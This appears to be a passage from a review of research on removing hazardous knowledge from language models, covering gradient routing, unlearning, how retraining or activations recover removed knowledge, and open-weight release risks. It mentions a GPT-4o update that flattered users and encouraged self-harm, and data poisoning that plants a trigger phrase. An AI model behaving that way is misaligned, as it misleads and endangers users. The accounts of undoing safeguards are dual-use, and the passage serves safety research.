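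When this model trains on virology papers, the virology module is active alongside the main network. The module learns from every batch of these papers, but the main network learns from only about half of them. On general text, the main network always learns, and a randomly chosen module is active a fifth of the time so that the network works with or without modules. After training, a developer can switch on any combination of the four modules, which gives 16 versions of the model.

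Letting the main network learn from some of the hazardous text helps it retain wanted knowledge but makes the removal less complete. In an experiment with children's stories, the researchers varied how often this happened, from never to always. They scored the models by compute ratio, which is 1 minus the compute penalty, so an ordinary model scores 1. The score on topics they wanted to keep rose from 0.88 to 1.04, but the score on topics they had switched off also rose, from 0.69 to 0.89.

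The table compares GRAM with other methods on the same kind of stories, using a model with about 26 million parameters. The adapter method trains a model on filtered data, then adds a small set of extra weights for each topic. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that makes a trained model's predictions on unwanted text as uncertain as possible.

| Method | General stories | Topic kept | Topics removed | Topics removed, after retraining |
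|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtered model with adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The score on removed topics was still 0.77, and the filtered models did no better, because a model that has never trained on stories about aliens can still predict most of the words in one. The difference is clearer in the models' writing. Given an opening in which a boy hears a strange whirring sound before dawn, GRAM wrote about a small, glowing alien when its alien module was on and about tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

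GRAM also nearly matched filtering on the four real subjects at 800 million parameters, with one training run instead of the five that filtering needed. Retraining mostly reversed MaxEnt but had much less effect on GRAM.

### Results in larger models

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, keeping virology and removing the other three subjects. As the models grew, GRAM and filtering left them further behind an ordinary model on the removed subjects, with little change on general text. The researchers suspect that a small model's progress on any subject comes mostly from learning general language, which removal doesn't affect, while more of a larger model's progress comes from learning the subject itself.

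The evidence is weaker for the largest models, because the researchers trained each method only once at 2 and 5 billion parameters. GRAM's score on virology was also unexpectedly high at 5 billion parameters. They attribute this to a change in how they combined gradients, which made the extra virology training they had used in smaller models unnecessary. They didn't rerun the model with a corrected setting.

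Resistance to retraining also improved with model size, but the test became easier to pass because every model received the same amount of text, about 500,000 tokens on each removed subject. That is roughly a fifth of what the smallest model had originally trained on for each subject, and about 0.2 percent of what the largest had. The SGTM experiment used far more, 92 million tokens. GRAM withstood a small amount of retraining about as well as filtering did, but the researchers expect a larger amount to restore some of the knowledge.

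When every document is labelled correctly, GRAM has little advantage over the adapter method, which did about as well on the real subjects. Adapters also guarantee that the main network never trains on text labelled hazardous. But switching on all four adapters together lowered the model's scores, whereas GRAM's modules didn't interfere with one another.

GRAM's clearest advantage appeared when the researchers removed half the labels from the training data of a 400-million-parameter model. On the removed subjects, where lower is better, GRAM scored 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and adapters, which had to treat unlabelled text as general text. Its score on general text was slightly worse, at 0.96 compared with 0.99. The researchers attribute the result to absorption but haven't tested that explanation directly. An online post, *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*,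 argues for the approach partly on the grounds that it tolerates hazardous text wrongly labelled as safe.

### Limits of deletable parameters

A developer has to choose the subjects before training, so these methods can't remove anything from existing models. If a new kind of hazard becomes apparent later, the model will have no module for it. The version for single sources has the same problem, because Ghosal and colleagues don't know how to handle a request that doesn't match one of the sources they defined at the start.

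The choice is also difficult because subjects overlap. Making vaccines and developing biological weapons require some of the same knowledge, and no arrangement of modules can cleanly separate two capabilities that rely on the same facts. Switching off a broad module would also remove useful medical knowledge, as happened with SGTM, while a narrow module might leave enough knowledge in the main network to be dangerous.

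Even 5 billion parameters is small compared with the leading commercial models, and Anthropic hasn't applied GRAM to its production models. Nobody has tested whether alignment training would preserve the separation between the modules and the main network.

Shilov and colleagues expect that a model trained with SGTM, like one trained on filtered data, could still use hazardous information supplied in its prompt. An online comment, *Does GRAM remain useful when models become capable of learning continually*, asks whether GRAM would still help once models can work out missing knowledge for themselves.

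Unlike filtering, these methods create the hazardous capability before removing it. A developer that publishes a model's weights can delete the modules first. AE Studio, the company that led the work, reports in its newsletter *GRAM momentum edition* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has named this research as a promising way to make such releases safer. But a company that wants to offer the model's virology knowledge to approved laboratories has to keep that module on its servers. Safety then depends on checking who the users are and on protecting the weights, because anyone who stole the complete model could switch the module on.

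## What memorized text can and cannot show about dangerous capabilities

The clearest evidence about removal comes from text that researchers can check word for word, such as novels, inserted passages and invented personal details. People who want to misuse a model need facts and skills rather than exact text, so these experiments matter for safety only to the extent that their results also hold for facts and skills. The table compares the three kinds of target.

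| | Passage | Fact | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| How researchers test it | Give the opening and compare the continuation with the original | Ask for it in several wordings | Set new tasks that weren't in the training data |
| How often training repeats it | Usually many times, in the same words | From a few times to many thousands, in varying words | Nobody can count, because many different documents contribute |
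| Whether a model can infer it | Only the predictable parts | Sometimes, from related facts or by ruling out alternatives | Sometimes, by reasoning from simpler skills |
| What counts as removal | The model reproduces no more of it than a model never trained on it | After retraining on other facts, the model does no better than one that never learned it | No agreed standard, because it's unclear which documents a reference model should leave out |

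Models seem to learn facts and skills from training text in different ways. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) estimated how strongly documents in a sample of 2.5 billion training tokens influenced the answers of two models. For factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55 percent of the time for a 7-billion-parameter model and 30 percent of the time for a 35-billion-parameter one. For reasoning questions, it almost never did, even when the sample contained the answer. Documents that influenced one mathematical problem tended to influence others of the same type, so the models had probably learned a general procedure from them. A developer might therefore be able to identify the documents that taught a model a fact, but not a specific set that taught it a skill.

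Procedures may also be more useful to a model than facts. *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) supplied models with either facts, such as definitions and formulas, or procedures, such as plans and ways of checking an answer. Both helped, but procedures generally helped more. So a model that had lost only the hazardous facts could still help with a dangerous task.

### Why a passage might be the easy case

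Huang and colleagues found that models recall memorized passages partly by rebuilding them with general language ability, and that changed prompts could recover passages after unlearning. This happened even though passages should be the easiest thing to remove, since a developer knows exactly which words the model shouldn't produce. A skill should be harder to remove, because it consists largely of general abilities that the model uses for everything else.

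The reconstruction account is uncertain for large models, but similar failures to unlearn hazardous facts also support the argument. Deeb and Roger recovered most of these facts by retraining, and Shone and Dunlap concluded that most of the methods they tested hide knowledge. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) cites an experiment in which training an RMU model on as few as 10 unrelated examples restored most of its hazardous capabilities.

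Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, compared memorized text and facts in the same models. They trained small models on 10,000 invented biographies, then made them unlearn the answers to questions about some of the people. Models trained to reply "I don't know" to those questions could still complete the biographies almost perfectly, scoring at least 98 percent. With gradient ascent, larger models lost the answers but retained more of the biographies than smaller models did. A model can therefore still reproduce a fact when completing memorized text, even if it no longer gives that fact when asked directly. The comparison slightly favors text, though, because the unlearning used only the questions, not the biographies.

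### Where the comparison breaks down

Famous passages are poor stand-ins for hazardous details because they appear far more often in training data. Krishnan and colleagues trained their models on some of the biographies ten times as often as on the rest. After gradient ascent, the smallest model could answer few questions about either group, but its score for completing the rarer biographies had fallen about 20 points more than its score for the common ones. The researchers found the same pattern with real facts in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, which forgot rarely mentioned capital cities faster than frequently mentioned ones. A laboratory detail that appears in a handful of papers may therefore be easier to unlearn than the opening of *Harry Potter*.

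How easily a fact can be removed may depend on its connections to the model's other knowledge as well as its rarity. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) tested models that handle both images and text. Recall of invented facts added by fine-tuning collapsed during the first pass through the unlearning data, while recall of knowledge from pretraining faded much more slowly. The paper suggests that the invented facts are more isolated from the model's other knowledge. A hazardous detail could be rare and still be closely connected to ordinary biology, so it isn't clear whether it would fade quickly or slowly.

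Exact recall is easier to break than a skill, since a model can often solve a problem another way or correct its mistake. The curvature edit by Merullo and colleagues stopped a model from reciting most memorized passages but barely lowered its score on biology questions. So a method's success on passages is weak evidence that it would work on a skill. Failure on passages is stronger evidence that it would fail on a skill, unless the passages were repeated much more often in training than the hazardous knowledge.

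Even tests aimed at hazardous knowledge can give conflicting results. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that reduced the success rate of open-ended hazardous requests by 91.4 percent in a 4-billion-parameter model. The model's score on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell only from 49.3 to 48.0 percent. The paper concludes that the method mainly trains the model to refuse. Someone who had narrowed a problem to a few options could still use the model to choose between them.

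Removing memorized passages from a model can also remove the related facts if training has kept both in the same neurons. When Ghosal and colleagues switched off the neurons reserved for the *Harry Potter* books, their model did no better on 200 fill-in-the-blank questions about the books than a model that had never been trained on the books. This result is encouraging for removing knowledge that comes from a known source, but it doesn't help with skills that a model can work out for itself.

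### Working out what has been removed

Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, tested whether models could reinvent 20 classic computer science algorithms, such as Dijkstra's method for finding the shortest path through a network. They trained three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters to stop revealing a chosen algorithm, rewarding readable answers that did not disclose it. They then gave the models programming problems that required a method as efficient as that algorithm. The models could run code and received comments on failed attempts.

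Without hints, at least one of the models solved problems for 11 of the 20 algorithms. The largest model succeeded in 88 percent of its attempts at the problems designed for Dijkstra's method. No model recovered any of the six algorithms rated most difficult. With step-by-step hints, two of the models succeeded at least once with every algorithm.

The results without hints probably overstate how much the models reinvented, because unlearning may have left parts of the algorithms in the weights, so Zhao and colleagues treat these results as an approximate upper bound. Preventing a model from writing words in an algorithm's name, without any unlearning, also greatly reduced its success, which suggests that the models relied on familiar cues. But a more capable model could probably derive more than these small ones did.

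Algorithms are relatively easy to rediscover because a model can test an idea by running code. Rediscovery is a particular concern in cybersecurity, where a model may get equally quick feedback. A biological procedure, however, has to work in a laboratory and may depend on measurements that nobody could obtain by reasoning. Removing facts could therefore hinder a model for longer in biology than in cybersecurity, although no experiment has compared the two directly.

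### What "unlearning" should promise

If a model can rediscover a skill, it's unclear what a developer should promise when claiming to have removed it. Three position papers from 2026 give different answers.

Yoon and colleagues want the term "unlearning" reserved for making a model match one retrained without a specified set of data. Their best argument concerns derived capabilities, abilities a model gains from some data and can apply beyond it. In data poisoning, for example, an attacker adds training examples so that a certain phrase later makes the model misbehave. The attacker doesn't care whether the model can recite those examples. If unlearning stops the recitation but the phrase still triggers the misbehavior, the data's most important effect remains, and comparing the model with a retrained one would reveal this. Yoon and colleagues report that existing methods often fail to remove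 such behavior.

The standard also guards against removing too much, since the unlearned model should keep any ability that the retrained one has. It gives developers a fixed target because training without a given file has a definite meaning, whereas people can reasonably disagree about how much chemistry a model should discuss. But matching the retrained model doesn't guarantee safety. Yoon and colleagues accept that the retrained model may still answer a hazardous question if other documents contain the answer.

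Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, respond to this problem by separating two aims. Let D be all the training data, S the examples that a developer has collected, and S* every example of the same concept in D. Then

untraining: match a model trained on D without S

unlearning: match a model trained on D without S*

Suppose the training data contains 10,000 documents about a dangerous technique and the developer has found 1,000 of them. A model trained on the other 9,000 would probably know the technique almost as well, so untraining would change very little. Unlearning requires a method that can generalize from the 1,000 documents to the whole technique. (Confusingly, Yoon and colleagues reserve the word "unlearning" for what this paper calls untraining.)

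Memorized passages are a poor proxy for hazardous knowledge, largely because the two depend on training documents differently. A memorized passage strongly affects how well the model predicts that passage and may affect little else, so untraining all its copies can be enough to remove it. A single document about virology may have almost no effect of its own, because many others contain the same information. A method that untrains passages perfectly could therefore leave the model's knowledge of virology unchanged.

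Tests can mislead in the same way. Privacy researchers often check whether an outsider can tell that particular documents were in the training data. A model could still know the technique even if an outsider couldn't detect any of the 1,000 documents. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* cites research which found that existing methods also erase knowledge supported by the retained data, and suggests that they should remove only what the forget set added. That would be right for a copyright complaint, but for knowledge of a weapon, it could leave in place whatever the retained data also supports.

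Triantafillou and colleagues define unlearning on the assumption that leaving some set of examples out of training would produce a model without the concept. General capabilities, the hardest cases, may have no such set, and the researchers exclude them from the definition. Even for a narrower concept, a developer usually can't list every relevant example.

Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, reject the retrained model as the standard for unlearning. They prefer a model that trained on a person's data but is guaranteed not to reveal it over one that never trained on that data but may still reveal private information, because users are affected by what a model produces. Retraining can't provide that guarantee, as the researchers showed by getting pictures of SpongeBob SquarePants from an image generator whose training data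 contained none.

Models with similar weights can also behave differently. Alkhatib and colleagues flipped the signs of some first-layer weights in five image classifiers. This changed the weights by at most 2 percent overall, but accuracy fell by 12 to 82 points.

They propose a statistical guarantee on the outputs. The developer chooses a rule for deciding whether an answer is acceptable, and the model must satisfy

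P(acceptable answer on material to keep) ≥ 1 − α

P(unacceptable answer on material to forget) ≥ β

If "acceptable" means correct, with α at 0.05 and β at 0.99, the model must answer at least 95 percent of ordinary questions correctly and fail on at least 99 percent of hazardous ones. The developer can achieve this by changing the weights, adding a filter or both. The definition works less well for rules that score only how harmful an answer is, which Alkhatib and colleagues also have in mind, because the model would have to give harmful answers on one of the two sets to meet both conditions.

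A low error rate may also be poor protection against a persistent user. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of producing a hazardous answer, 100 independent attempts have a 63 percent chance of producing at least one. The guarantee also depends on future questions resembling those used to calibrate it, but attackers choose their questions carefully. Alkhatib and colleagues call this limitation substantive but think newer statistical methods can manage it. They also support work on making weights resistant to attack, as a separate goal.

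The right standard for removal depends on the request. If an author wants a book removed, the natural comparison is a model retrained without the book. That standard is too weak for hazardous knowledge unless the developer has found nearly all the relevant documents, so the broader aim of removing the concept fits better. When the target is a skill with no identifiable source, the developer can measure little except the model's behavior.

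### Knowledge with good and bad uses

Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, think unlearning is most promising for privacy, where developers can identify the data they need to remove. They argue that it can't be a complete solution for controlling capabilities, partly because so much knowledge is dual-use. For example, a security engineer and an attacker may ask the same question about a software flaw, so deleting the answer takes it away from both.

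A model may also be dangerous because of how it combines harmless knowledge. It could rebuild an attack from basic programming concepts, and a developer couldn't remove all of those and still have a useful coding assistant. Zhao and colleagues' experiment partly supports this argument, at least for simple algorithms.

Removing hazardous knowledge can create new risks. A model that no longer understands security flaws may fail to avoid them in the code it writes. Barez and colleagues also warn that a model that has lost one way of making a dangerous chemical might find another that is harder to detect, but they give no experimental evidence for this.

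Unlearning also raises practical concerns. When a developer handles removal requests one after another, each later round starts with a model that earlier rounds have damaged. The developer may also need to revise what to remove as people discover new ways to misuse a model. And most tests take place immediately after unlearning, so they can't show whether the model would rebuild a capability over a long period of use.

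### Hosted models and released weights

The importance of these limits depends on who holds the weights. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can check who the users are, filter requests and answers, and monitor for misuse. It can also withdraw a flawed update, as OpenAI did in April 2025 after outside testers found that a new version of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI released. People download that model more than 3 million times a month, and OpenAI has no reliable way to stop them from using or sharing their copies.

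Suppression can be a useful extra safeguard for a hosted model because other safeguards sometimes fail. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes one such failure. A model that had unlearned hazardous material might have been less likely to reveal it in those conversations.

But determined users may find prompts that get around suppression. Some companies also let customers fine-tune hosted models, and researchers have used such services to weaken safeguards. Such a model shares some of the risks of a released one, although the company can still monitor what customers do.

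People who download a model's weights can disable its filters, train it further and examine its activations. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* explains mathematically why access to activations matters. In its analysis, the part of the model that turns activations into words controls how much of a secret appears in the output, while the rest of the network determines how much of it the activations contain. Unlearning can therefore remove almost all of the secret from the output while leaving it in the activations.

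Safeguards designed to survive further training haven't held up well either. Their developers often report that they resist training on thousands of examples, but according to Casper and colleagues, the best withstand only several hundred training steps when other researchers attack them. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards.

Developers who release weights therefore have a much stronger reason to keep hazardous knowledge out of them. Even without that knowledge, a model can use hazardous information supplied in its prompt, as O'Brien and colleagues found with filtered models, and anyone can connect a downloaded model to a search engine. Human experts are better than novices at finding technical answers online, so a model that knows nothing about a subject might also search less effectively. Casper and colleagues say they know of no direct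 test of this in large models.

One proposal is to release models in stages, starting with limited access so that the developer can watch for unexpected uses and improve the safeguards. This could reveal some kinds of misuse before the release becomes irreversible. It wouldn't reveal how people might modify the model once they had the weights, so developers would have to test those modifications themselves beforehand. Casper and colleagues found that the technical reports for most leading open models don't describe any such tests.
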